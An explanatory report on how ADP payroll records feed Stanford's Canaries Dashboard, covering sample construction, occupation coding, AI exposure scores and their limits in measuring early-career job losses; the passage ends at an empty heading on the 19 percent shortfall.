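# The ADP payroll data behind Stanford's AI Economic Indicators

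## What the AI Economic Indicators are and what ADP supplies

The AI Economic Indicators are a free public website where the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes regularly updated measures of how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting jobs, growth and business. The lab launched the site on June 10, 2026. Part of the site uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for about one in six workers in the United States. Each month, the lab and ADP's economists use these records to count how many people in each age group work in occupations that AI could change a great deal, and how many work in occupations it could barely change. The best-known finding is that since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI has caused.

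### The platform and its three dashboards

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who came to Stanford from MIT in 2020, directs the lab. He also co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures AI use in businesses. The case for the platform is that the standard economic statistics were not designed with AI in mind. AI can change people's work task by task, and it can give consumers value that ordinary price measures miss. In its launch announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) warned that economists could overlook real shifts, good or bad, or recognize them only long afterwards, and Brynjolfsson described the present state of knowledge as "flying blind."

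The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sets out five questions to answer on the home page of its *AI Economic Indicators*. They concern employment and wages, output and productivity, consumer benefits that the usual metrics may miss, the skills employers look for, and whether people use AI to replace human labor or to complement it. The dashboards that opened in June cover employment, aggregate growth and AI adoption, and the lab has promised more. The platform's named funders are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Siegel Family Endowment, alongside individual donors. ADP is not listed as a funder, but it contributes data and its research staff's time.

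ADP's data go into only one of the three dashboards, the Canaries Dashboard. The lab runs it jointly with ADP Research, the company's economics arm, headed by ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson. The dashboard is named after the canaries that miners once carried underground because gas would overcome the birds first. Similarly, some groups of workers may feel the effects of AI before the workforce as a whole does, and a change in their employment would then be an early warning. At launch the dashboard covered 25,000 firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation.

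The Transformation Tracker, which the lab called the Takeoff Tracker in its June announcement, contains no payroll records. The lab uses it to follow 12 aggregate US series, including output growth, productivity, interest rates and electricity generation, for signs that AI is pushing the economy into explosive growth. The idea goes back to a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six such signs; the lab kept three and added others. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes the method. For each series, the lab fits a trend to the years up to 2019, simulates the values expected if the series had stayed flat at its 2010 level, and compares recent figures with that range. A figure at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th counts as mild evidence.

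As of July 1, 2026, the lab placed two series in the strong category, four in the mild category and six in neither, and it saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The strong ratings need some care because the lab compares each series with a flat line, so a series that only continues an earlier rise can still be rated strong. For example, the lab rates capital's share of income as strong evidence while describing it as the continuation of a historical upward trend.

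The Adoption Monitor compiles surveys conducted by others, including surveys of individuals by Gallup, the Pew Research Center and two academic teams, and, for businesses, a survey of senior executives in seven countries. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated on November 18, 2026, reports that the share of Americans who said they used generative AI at work or in private life reached 62 percent in May. One survey shows a fall in use at work, while two show a continued rise toward 50 percent.

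Numbers in the AI Economic Indicators may come from the national accounts, a questionnaire or payrolls. Only the payroll numbers are based on ADP data.

### What a payroll processor does and what it knows

Every pay period, an employer has to calculate what it owes each worker, withhold taxes and other deductions, pay the worker, and send the taxes to the authorities. Many employers hire a payroll processor, such as ADP (Automatic Data Processing), to do this. ADP also handles the money. According to its *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), a trust holds most of the clients' funds until they are paid to employees, tax authorities and other payees.

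To run payrolls, ADP has to know who is on each one, how much each person earns and when the payment is due. It collected these records to pay people, and researchers began using them later. Economists call such records administrative data, as opposed to survey answers. The pay amounts tend to be accurate because an error would put the wrong amount in somebody's bank account. Occupation data doesn't have the same safeguard, since ADP can pay a person correctly without knowing their occupation. The Canaries Dashboard leaves out workers whose records have no occupation code.

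ADP (2026) reports more than 1.1 million clients in over 140 countries. In an October 2025 note, *How representative is ADP employment data?*, Brynjolfsson puts the US portion, which is the relevant one here, at more than 26 million workers and more than 500,000 employers. Those workers make up one in six of all US workers and one in five in the private sector.

He also describes two databases. One holds headcounts for each payroll account, which ADP treats as roughly equivalent to a single workplace. The other holds individual payments and lets researchers follow the same anonymized person from month to month. ADP can also distinguish people on a payroll from people who were paid in a given period. The two counts diverged during the pandemic, when many workers stayed on payrolls without pay.

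The dashboard covers 4.6 million workers, which is something like 3 percent of the US workforce and less than a fifth of the people ADP pays. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reported for Fortune that the dashboard processes payroll data covering roughly one in six American workers, but that figure describes ADP's whole business. The dashboard's sample is still very large for a monthly statistic. However, the workers in it are employed by firms that chose to buy ADP's services, and those firms were not selected to represent the country.

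### From a jobs report to a dashboard

Stanford and ADP had worked together for four years before the launch, at first on the National Employment Report, which had no particular connection to AI. ADP had published this monthly estimate of private-sector jobs since 2006. The report originally forecast the official government figure, so readers judged it by how close it came. In April 2022, ADP announced that it would collaborate with Brynjolfsson's lab (ADP, 2022), and at the end of June it suspended the report to rebuild it.

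The new version appeared on August 31, 2022. Just before the release, ADP Research's *MainStreet Macro* (2022) explained that the report would stop predicting the government's number and would instead use payrolls to measure employment independently. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *National Employment Report (ADP)* says Stanford's role was to help ensure that methods and models were "academically rigorous." Brynjolfsson and Richardson led the project and now lead the dashboard.

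The turn to AI came in August 2025, when Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, the labor economist Bharat Chandar and the research scientist Ruyu Chen, published the first version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" They used ADP's individual records to compare employment across ages and occupations after the arrival of ChatGPT, and reported that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. ADP Research promoted the paper on its site alongside its own earlier finding that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years before. Critics quickly offered other explanations for the decline, and Lichtenberg lists the main ones: rising interest rates, overhiring in the technology sector, remote work and leftover noise from the pandemic.

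The paper has changed several times since, so it matters which version a figure comes from. The November 13, 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records through September 2025. In February 2026 the same three researchers published a follow-up, "Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing," which examined rival explanations for the decline and when it began. The follow-up revised the timing, finding that with the fullest set of statistical controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now attributes the earlier part of the decline to causes that are probably unrelated to AI.

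The platform followed on June 10, 2026, with payroll data through April. In July, ADP Research began publishing a short monthly summary of the dashboard. The first, Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, covered June, so the figures reach the public within weeks. On July 22, the paper's three authors presented the platform in a public webinar with Richardson and Connacher Murphy, the research manager who turns the lab's studies into regularly updated measures.

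The latest large revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) came in August and extended the records through June 2026. The lab's August 12 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), calls the results descriptive patterns and says that the payroll data alone cannot establish how much of the change AI caused. It adds that improvements to the data processing barely changed the raw patterns but made some estimates more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

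The paper and the dashboard are separate sources, though people often quote them as if they were one. The dashboard largely follows the paper's method, on a related but not identical sample of firms. It reports plain employment trends, while the paper also contains regressions, statistical models meant to separate the role of AI exposure from other influences. The 19 percent shortfall for young workers reported in August 2026 comes from the paper, and the decline of 3.8 percent a year that accompanied the launch comes from the dashboard.

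The two partners also describe the dashboard differently. In her column on the launch, *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, Richardson wrote that it "has already shown us AI's effects" on software development and customer service. The lab is more careful on its page, where it describes the dashboard as measuring a correlation between exposure scores and employment trends, not a causal link. The lab's wording is more reliable because a count of employees by occupation cannot show why an employer hired fewer of them.

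### Terms and government sources

An occupation code is the number a job is assigned from the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of occupations. Firms make up their own job titles, so researchers use the code to group a "customer happiness associate" at one firm with a "call center agent" at another. The dashboard distinguishes more than 730 occupations.

AI exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in an occupation. *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a July slide deck (Chandar, 2026), reduces it to which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders score near the top, while home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, score low. Each occupation gets a single score, regardless of employer, so a proofreader whose firm forbids AI has the same exposure as one whose firm uses a chatbot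 for most of its proofreading.

Four government sources serve as comparisons for the payroll figures. Two are household surveys. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is monthly and supplies the official unemployment rate, while the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau runs, is larger and annual. The other two use data from employers. For one of these, the Current Employment Statistics (CES), the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many people they paid in the week containing the 12th, and uses the answers to produce the jobs figure reported in the news.

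The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) comes closest to a full count. It draws on the records that employers must file under state unemployment insurance laws, and according to Brynjolfsson it captures more than 95 percent of US employment. However, each quarter's figures are published five or six months after the quarter ends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and ADP both adjust their monthly job estimates once a year to match the QCEW. Richardson explains in *Jobs and data* that ADP needs the correction partly because businesses that outsource their payroll tend to grow faster than others. The National Employment Report includes this correction but the current Canaries Dashboard does not, although the lab plans to reweight the sample in future versions.

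## Which payroll records are used and how the sample is drawn

ADP processes pay for more than 26 million people in the United States, and the Canaries Dashboard covers 4.6 million of them. The lab includes only workers who have an occupation code and whose employer has five years of history with ADP. Each requirement addresses a problem in the raw records, but each also has a drawback.

### What a payroll record contains

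The basic unit in the data is one worker at one firm in one month. For each unit, ADP has a record of how much the firm paid the worker and when, the worker's year of birth, and the firm's industry and location. It often also has the worker's job title and gender.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues define employment as the number of these worker-firm pairings, so a person with full-time jobs at two firms in the sample counts twice. This hardly affects the totals, because fewer than one worker in a thousand holds two such jobs.

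The researchers estimate workers' ages because ADP, to protect privacy, gives them only the year of birth. A worker born in 2000 could be either 25 or 26 in June 2026. The researchers assign birth months according to how births are spread over the year in US health statistics. This should put about the right number of people in each age group, although some people near the cutoffs will be in the wrong one.

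The people in an age group also change over time. Of the workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, only those who had turned 22 in the previous five months or so were still under 26 in June 2026. The figures for early-career workers therefore compare one set of young people with a later, mostly different set.

ADP Research bases the National Employment Report mainly on active employment, which counts everyone on a payroll, whether or not they were paid. Brynjolfsson describes this measure as less volatile and, in normal times, better at matching the government's near-complete count of jobs. The Canaries paper includes only workers with positive earnings, so a nurse on unpaid leave can be counted in the report but not in the paper.

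The paper measures wages by annual base salary, adjusted for inflation. This excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed to AI. If a software company kept its starting salary the same but halved the shares it gives new programmers, their total pay would fall, but the paper's pay figures would not show the drop.

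### What the records lack

The researchers do not know each worker's education, so when they test whether education could explain the decline among young workers, they use the share of people in each occupation who had a college degree in the 2017 American Community Survey. All receptionists, for example, get the same value whether or not they have a degree.

The data also don't record why a job ended. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm after being absent from it the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one month to the next. They divide the total hires or separations over 12 months by the group's headcount at the start of that year. Layoffs, resignations and retirements all count as separations. A switch to part-time hours may count as one too, since the main sample includes only full-time employees.

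The researchers generally cannot tell where people go when they leave the sample. They may be unemployed, but they may also have gone to graduate school or to a better job at a firm that uses another payroll processor. A fall in the number of young programmers at firms in the sample therefore doesn't measure how many young programmers are out of work.

For a study of AI, the most serious gap in the ADP data is that they don't identify which employers use it. Other economists have identified AI-using firms from job postings and from what executives tell investors, but the Stanford researchers cannot match this information to ADP's records because the firms are anonymous. At best, they can group US states by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to the size of the state's labor force. This grouping does not show whether a particular employer gave AI a task it used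 to give a new graduate.

Outsiders cannot check the payroll records because the researchers use them under an agreement that prevents the records from being published. ADP also has the right to review the paper for confidential information. Other economists can download occupation-level results from the dashboard and request the paper's code, but they have no payroll records to run it on.

### How job titles become occupation codes

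ADP's research team assigns an occupation code to each of the company's more than 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "Plant documentation control specialist." The team also considers the job description, industry, location and other information. The codes are therefore ADP's estimates rather than codes that employers reported to the government.

The dashboard covers more than 730 occupations, which contain about ten job titles each on average. ADP's codes follow the 2010 edition of the government's classification, while the AI exposure scores follow the 2018 edition, so the researchers use a conversion table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also merges some detailed codes so that the sources match. In the paper's lists of occupations, for example, registered nurses include critical care nurses and clinical nurse specialists, and bartenders include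 baristas and fast-food workers.

Some of the occupation codes look wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the largest occupations in their data in October 2022 for each exposure quintile. In the most exposed quintile, chief executives are the largest occupation, ahead of customer service representatives. In the middle quintile, taxi drivers and chauffeurs outnumber registered nurses, and in the second-lowest, baggage porters and bellhops outnumber cashiers. ADP's system probably gives some common but vague titles the wrong code, since it is hard to believe that its clients employ more chief executives than customer service representatives. Other differences from the national workforce may arise because the sample includes only full-time workers at ADP's clients, and many cashiers work part-time.

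A worker with the wrong occupation code may end up in the wrong exposure group. If these errors stay the same over time, they should mostly blur the differences between groups and would not by themselves produce a decline that starts after 2022. Errors that change over time are more of a concern. If many firms gave their junior programmers a new title, and ADP assigned that title to another occupation, employment of young programmers would appear to fall without anyone losing a job. The paper's finding does not depend on programmers alone, which limits how much any one such change could distort it.

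### Workers without a job title

About 30 percent of the workers in the paper's sample have no job title. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped these workers. For the August 2026 version, they filled in as many of the missing job codes as they could from each worker's history.

If a worker's occupation code is missing in some month, the researchers use the most recent earlier code or, if there is none, the next later one. Suppose a paralegal joined a firm in January 2022, but her title did not reach ADP's records until March 2024. The researchers count her as a paralegal from January 2022; otherwise she would first appear in the count in March 2024, as though the firm had just hired her. They still exclude anyone who never has a code.

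The procedure assumes that people did not change occupations during the gap. Its accuracy also depends on how well workers with titles match workers without them. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove titles go missing at random. They find little relationship between a worker's age and trends in missing titles, but clearer differences between industries. The share of missing codes jumped in September and October 2025, and filling in the gaps made that jump smaller.

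Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how much the choice affects the result by comparing employment in June 2026 with November 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile. Employment was 8 percent lower when they filled in no codes, 7 percent lower when they only looked backward for a code, and 12 percent lower when they used both steps, the method they chose. Employment in the least exposed occupations grew in all three cases.

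The researchers conclude that the procedure does not drive their findings. This is true of the direction of the change but less so of its size, because a 12 percent decline is 50 percent larger than an 8 percent one.

Part of the difference may be mechanical. The second step, which looks forward for a code, works well for early months, which have years of later records to search, but badly for the latest months and not at all for the last one. It therefore tends to add more workers to the early part of the series than to the end, which makes any decline look steeper. Looking backward tends to do the opposite, which would fit the slightly smaller decline when the researchers use that step alone. Both effects should apply to more- and less-exposed occupations alike, so the comparison between the two is probably more reliable than the size of either change. It would be distorted only if exposed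 occupations get their titles later or more rarely than others, which is possible given the differences between industries.

Another sign that coding choices matter comes from the paper's statistical model, which compares more- and less-exposed jobs within the same firm. In the August 2025 version, the model estimated that young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 11 percent relative to the least exposed. With the same rules for including firms, the August 2026 version estimates a fall of about 5 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimated fall for the second-most-exposed quintile grew slightly between versions, from about 10 to 12 percent. Because the researchers had improved their conversion table, filled in missing codes and added almost a year of data, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

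The dashboard leaves out workers without a code, which avoids this guessing but makes its figures more sensitive to changes in record-keeping. Existing employees can look like new hires when a firm adds their titles, and employment can appear to drop when titles go missing, as they did in the fall of 2025.

### Why the sample keeps the same firms

Companies often start or stop using ADP for reasons unrelated to how many people they employ. To keep this from affecting the results, the researchers use a balanced sample, which contains only firms that were in the data throughout the period.

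Without a balanced sample, a client's departure from ADP would be counted as job losses. In a made-up example, three ADP clients employ young customer service representatives: Ash has 60, Birch has 40 and Cedar has 50. In 2024, Cedar switches to another payroll processor and keeps all 50 of its representatives. By June 2026, Ash has grown to 63 and Birch to 41. Counting every representative in ADP's records would show a fall from 150 to 104, or 31 percent, even though the three firms together have grown from 150 to 154. A balanced sample excludes Cedar from the start, so the count rises from 100 to 104. That 4 percent growth is close to the true figure of just under 3 percent.

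Now suppose that Cedar went bankrupt and all 50 representatives lost their jobs. ADP's records would look exactly the same, because they would show only that Cedar was no longer a client. In this case, the 31 percent fall is correct and the 4 percent growth is badly wrong. The balanced sample also leaves out new companies. If Dogwood opens in 2023 and hires 20 young representatives, the sample excludes them, even if Dogwood has used ADP since it opened.

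The balanced sample measures hiring and job losses at firms that survived and stayed with ADP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that this limits how well the dashboard can capture jobs moving between firms, firms opening and closing, and firms changing payroll provider. The sample also depends on what ADP treats as a firm. ADP organizes its client relationships around payroll accounts, which do not always match legal companies. A client that rearranged its accounts after a merger could look like one firm leaving and another arriving.

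The restriction makes a big difference to total employment. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the paper's balanced sample grew by 6.3 percent. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7 percent and varied more from month to month. National payroll employment grew by about 3 percent, so neither version closely matches the national trend. The balanced figure is probably too high because firms that survive tend to grow faster. The 3.7 percent fall probably reflects changes in which firms and workers were in ADP's data more than it reflects job losses.

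The main finding, the gap among young workers, is much more reliable than any statement about how fast total employment at these firms is growing. When the researchers repeated their comparison of age and exposure groups with all firms included, the results were similar, which is good evidence that the balanced sample does not cause the gap. The similarity makes sense if clients come and go at about the same rate across more- and less-exposed occupations, because this turnover would then affect each group about equally.

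Letting firms enter and leave the sample only partly tests what happens at new companies, because a startup appears in the data only once it becomes an ADP client. Some of the missing entry-level jobs could have moved to startups that use other payroll processors. The paper notes that applications to start new businesses have run well above their pre-pandemic level. It also cites early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. If so, including them would not account for many of the missing jobs.

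The balanced sample also leans toward larger employers. The dashboard's 25,000 firms make up at most 5 percent of ADP's US employers. They averaged 184 workers with occupation codes in November 2022, while ADP's employers average around 50 workers. Missing job titles cannot explain most of the drop from 26 million workers to 4.6 million. If 30 percent of all ADP workers lacked a title, about 18 million would still have one. Most of the remaining drop must come from the five-year rule or from the researchers using only part of ADP's records. The published descriptions do not give a count for each step.

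### The dashboard's sample and the paper's sample

The samples behind the dashboard and the paper differ in several ways.

| | Canaries Dashboard | August 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 25,000 at launch | Tens of thousands, according to the November 2025 version |
| Workers | 4.6 million with an occupation code in November 2022 | 3.5 to 5 million a month |
| Which workers | All those with an occupation code | Full-time, under 70, with positive earnings |
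| Missing occupation codes | Worker left out | Filled in from the worker's own history where possible |
| Occupations | More than 730 | 624 to 677 in the main-sample regressions, depending on age group |
| Period | Five years, moving forward each month | January 2021 to June 2026 |
| Longer version | None | January 2018 to June 2026 |

The rules on who counts as a worker are less clear for the dashboard than for the paper. The lab mentions only the two restrictions on firms and occupation codes, and says the dashboard "largely" follows the paper's method. If the dashboard includes part-time workers, the main pattern probably changes little, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they added part-time and temporary workers to their sample.

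The dashboard and the paper both include a large number of young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, or about 340,000 people. The November 2025 version of the paper included between 250,000 and 350,000 workers in that age group each month. By comparison, the Current Population Survey covers about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month.

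The first sample begins in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic. The researchers needed earlier years to see whether exposed occupations were already on a different path, so they built a second balanced sample of firms present in every month from January 2018 to June 2026. It is smaller, since fewer firms are present for all eight and a half years, and it leans even more toward stable, long-lived employers.

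This extra requirement matters little for the main comparison. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell relative to the least exposed by about 19 percentage points in the sample that starts in 2021, and by 18 points in the sample that starts in 2018. If the result came from keeping only firms that survive, we would expect requiring three more years of survival to change it more.

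### What changes when the window moves

At launch, the dashboard covered the five years ending in April 2026. Each month, the lab moves this window forward by a month. It adds firms that have just completed five years with ADP and removes firms that have just left, including from the figures for earlier months. A firm that joined ADP in the summer of 2021 was too new for the launch version but could enter a few months later. It could never enter the paper's main sample, which requires records from January 2021.

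The paper's sample also changes, but in a different way, because its starting month is fixed and its end month moves with each update. Firms therefore need more months of unbroken records each time. The requirement was 57 months in the November 2025 version and 66 months by August 2026. Any firm that left between those versions disappeared from the whole series.

The moving window creates a problem for the dashboard because all its employment indexes are measured against November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. If five years is counted as 60 months, the launch window began in May 2021 and included 18 months from before the release. The window ending in December 2026 will include only ten of those months, which makes it harder to see what was happening before ChatGPT. The last window to include November 2022 will end in October 2027. After that, the lab will have to lengthen the window,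 fix its first month or choose a new base month.

The changing sample affects comparisons between releases. Richardson reported that in June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower than a year earlier. A month later, Richardson reported a 3 percent decline for July. The smaller decline may mean that things were getting better for young workers, but it is also measured against the previous July, when employment may have been unusually low, and it comes from a slightly different set of firms.

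If about a third of the dashboard's 340,000 early-career workers are in the most exposed occupations, a change of 1.3 percentage points amounts to only around 1,500 people. Replacing a few ordinary firms would not normally move the figure that much, but adding or losing a very large employer might. The overall mix of occupations seems stable in the short run, since the most exposed quintile accounted for 38.3 percent of November 2022 employment in both the lab's description of the launch sample and its July release. Over a year or more, many more firms will have entered or left the sample.

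Each release covers the full five years for one fixed set of firms, so anyone comparing June with July can take both months from the latest release instead of comparing a new figure with one published earlier. The lab also plans to expand and reweight the sample. When it does, it will need to recalculate the earlier years in the same way, or employment may seem to jump or fall simply because the sample has changed.

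## How occupations are ranked by AI exposure and the employment gap is calculated

Payroll records show what job each person has but not whether AI could do it, so the Stanford researchers take an AI exposure score for each occupation from other studies. They sort the occupations into five groups by score and count the workers in each group every month. The 19 percent employment shortfall for young workers depends on all three steps.

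### Rating tasks one by one

Three researchers affiliated with OpenAI and a fourth at the University of Pennsylvania developed the main exposure score soon after ChatGPT's release. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) began with O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They asked whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for each task. The work had to be just as good, meaning that its recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped.

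A task gets the rating E1 if ChatGPT or a similar tool would be enough by itself. It gets E2 if the model alone would not be enough, but developers could build software on top of it that would. All other tasks get E0. An occupation's score, called β (beta), is the share of its tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E2 tasks count for half because someone first has to invest in the extra software. O*NET also labels tasks as core or supplemental, and core tasks get twice the weight. Here is how the calculation could look for a receptionist, with invented tasks and ratings:

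| Task | Type | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions by email | Core | 0.2 | E1 |
| Book appointments | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Keep a record of callers | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Greet visitors and show them where to go | Core | 0.2 | E0 |
| Draft letters | Supplemental | 0.1 | E1 |
| Keep the waiting area tidy | Supplemental | 0.1 | E0 |

The E1 tasks have a combined weight of 0.3 and the E2 tasks 0.4, so β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The average β across real occupations is about 0.34.

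An occupation would score 0.5 if ChatGPT could speed up all of its tasks but only with extra software, or if ChatGPT alone could speed up half of them and the rest could not be sped up even with that software. A receptionist's score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that AI can do half of the job. Each core task also has the same weight, whether it takes five minutes a day or all morning. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this produces some curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. They also call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they do not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

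### Who did the rating

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew what the models could do but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated.

The Stanford researchers use GPT-4's ratings of which jobs AI can speed up. These have an advantage over the human ratings because GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation, while the human raters mostly rated general activities without knowing whose job they were part of. In O*NET, for example, casino cashiers and online merchants share the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions." A cashier does this at a counter and an online merchant does it on a computer, so a single rating would be wrong for one of them.

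The human and GPT-4 ratings matched on about 66 percent of tasks, or 82 percent when comparing only whether a task is exposed at all. GPT-4's ratings also varied with the wording of the instructions, matching on 76 percent of tasks between two versions. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out when the researchers average the ratings over an occupation, and the human and GPT-4 scores agree much better for occupations than for tasks. The ranking is therefore good enough to separate accountants from roofers, but less reliable for two occupations with similar scores.

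The ratings are also old. They describe what people could do with GPT-3.5-generation models and with software that seemed feasible in early 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one set of software engineering problems on which AI's success rate rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. The age of the ratings matters less because the dashboard uses only the order of the occupations, which would stay the same if AI got better at everything. The ranking would be wrong if AI had improved most at work that seemed safe from AI in 2023.

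The early date is also an advantage, because most of the job losses had not happened yet and so could not have influenced the raters.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with five other exposure measures. One dates from 2018, well before ChatGPT, and another is based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each of the five, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 percent after November 2022, while it grew in the least exposed quintiles. The main pattern does not depend on the details of β. But the measures all tend to rank office work above manual work, so they would probably all show a similar decline if something other than AI had hurt young office workers.

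### Five groups of occupations, not of workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues match the scores to ADP's occupation codes by shortening the scores' eight-digit codes to six digits and then applying the conversion table. Some quite different jobs therefore get the same score. For example, the code for compliance officers also covers customs brokers and coroners, so all three fall in the most exposed quintile.

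The Stanford Digital Economy Lab then ranks the occupations by score and divides them into five groups. Every occupation has equal weight in this step, whether it employs a hundred people or a hundred thousand. With more than 730 occupations, each quintile contains just under 150 of them, but the number of workers differs greatly:

| Exposure quintile | Share of employment, November 2022 | Approximate number of workers | Some of the largest occupations |
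|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | 6.4% | 290,000 | Freight movers, housekeeping cleaners |
| 2 | 13.7% | 630,000 | Nursing assistants, repair workers |
| 3 | 13.9% | 640,000 | Registered nurses, retail salespersons |
| 4 | 27.7% | 1,270,000 | Sales managers, operations managers |
| 5 (most exposed) | 38.3% | 1,760,000 | Customer service representatives, accountants |

The employment shares come from the dashboard, and the worker numbers are those shares multiplied by the 4.6 million workers in its launch sample. The example occupations come from the paper's sample.

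The most exposed quintile has six times as many workers as the least exposed. This is partly because the occupational classification divides factory work very finely. The least exposed quintile includes separate occupations for people who operate wood saws, other woodworking machines, cutting and slicing machines, and machines that make paper goods. Customer service representatives, by contrast, share one code across almost every industry. Exposed occupations also make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the national workforce.

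The most exposed quintile therefore holds closer to two-fifths of workers than one-fifth. The two most exposed quintiles hold 66 percent of the sample's workers and 57 percent of those aged 22 to 25, so the "AI-exposed occupations" in the headline finding employ most people in the sample, not just a small group of programmers and call center agents.

All of an occupation's workers count toward its quintile, so moving one large occupation can noticeably change the quintile's trend. This seems to have happened with first-line production supervisors. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues placed them in the middle quintile. In the August 2026 version, they are the third-largest occupation in the second-most-exposed quintile, although one chart caption still gives the old group. The improved conversion table is the likely reason. The supervisors have crossed the line between exposed and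 less-exposed occupations in the headline comparison, but few of them are likely to be under 26, so the effect on the figure for young workers is probably small.

### A second measure: what people do with Claude

The β score is a judgment about what AI could speed up, while the Anthropic Economic Index is based on records of what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic's researchers matched several million conversations to the tasks in O*NET and published each task's share of the total. The Stanford researchers use these shares to calculate how much people use Claude for each occupation's tasks, relative to the number of workers in that occupation.

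The index also covers how people use Claude. Claude sorts the conversations into five patterns, plus a sixth category for those that fit none of them.

| Pattern | What happens | Type of usage |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user returns with results, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automation |
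| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | Complementary |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Complementary |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check or improve finished work | Complementary |

Anthropic calls the complementary patterns "augmentative." Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped that word in 2026 because growth economists already use "augmenting" in a different, technical sense.

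For each occupation, the researchers calculate the share of conversations that count as automation and the share that count as complementary, then rank the occupations separately by each share. In the March 2025 data, accountants and receptionists had some of the highest automation shares, while nursing assistants and marketing managers had some of the lowest. Registered nurses and chief executives had some of the highest complementary shares. The researchers put occupations with too few conversations in a separate group.

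The distinction is useful because two occupations can have the same β even if AI mostly takes over tasks in one and mostly helps people learn in the other. We might expect employment to fall in the first but not in the second.

However, the two categories describe conversations with Claude, and the effect on employment depends on what the employer does afterwards. A programmer who pastes in an error message and asks for a fix is using Claude for automation by this definition, even if the programmer keeps the job and finishes more work. A manager who refines a marketing plan with Claude is using it in a complementary way, even if a junior employee used to write the first draft.

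Anthropic's researchers match conversations to tasks rather than to users' jobs, so a student who wants help with a programming exercise adds to the figures for programmers. This may explain why general maintenance and repair workers had one of the highest complementary shares in March 2025. Many of those conversations could have come from people trying to fix something at home.

Occupations with higher automation shares also tend to account for more Claude conversations. Those in the lowest automation group averaged 0.05 percent of conversations each, compared with 0.73 percent in the highest group. Comparing occupations by automation share therefore partly compares them by how much Claude is used. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded occupations with little Claude usage and found similar results.

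The index covers only Anthropic's Claude. If insurance clerks mostly use Microsoft's Copilot or a tool their employer built, their occupation will look almost untouched by AI. The March 2025 release, which the paper uses for its main results, covers only Anthropic's consumer app, while later releases also include usage through the programming interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A change in an occupation's automation share between releases may therefore mean that its workers have started to delegate more, or only that Anthropic has added a different kind of customer to the data.

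The researchers pool the releases of September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 to check the March 2025 results. Some occupations look different in the newer data. Supervisors of office workers are an example of high automation in the March 2025 release and of high complementary usage in the later ones, though this is not necessarily a reversal, since an occupation can rank high on both. The link between automation and falling employment among young workers appears in both sets of data, while the pattern for complementary usage is less consistent.

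Another weakness is that the usage data come from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline in young workers' employment, whereas the β ratings date from the beginning of the period. If some employers had stopped hiring juniors for unrelated reasons and their remaining staff then used Claude to keep up, automation would be correlated with job losses that AI had not caused.

### How the 19 percent shortfall is calculated

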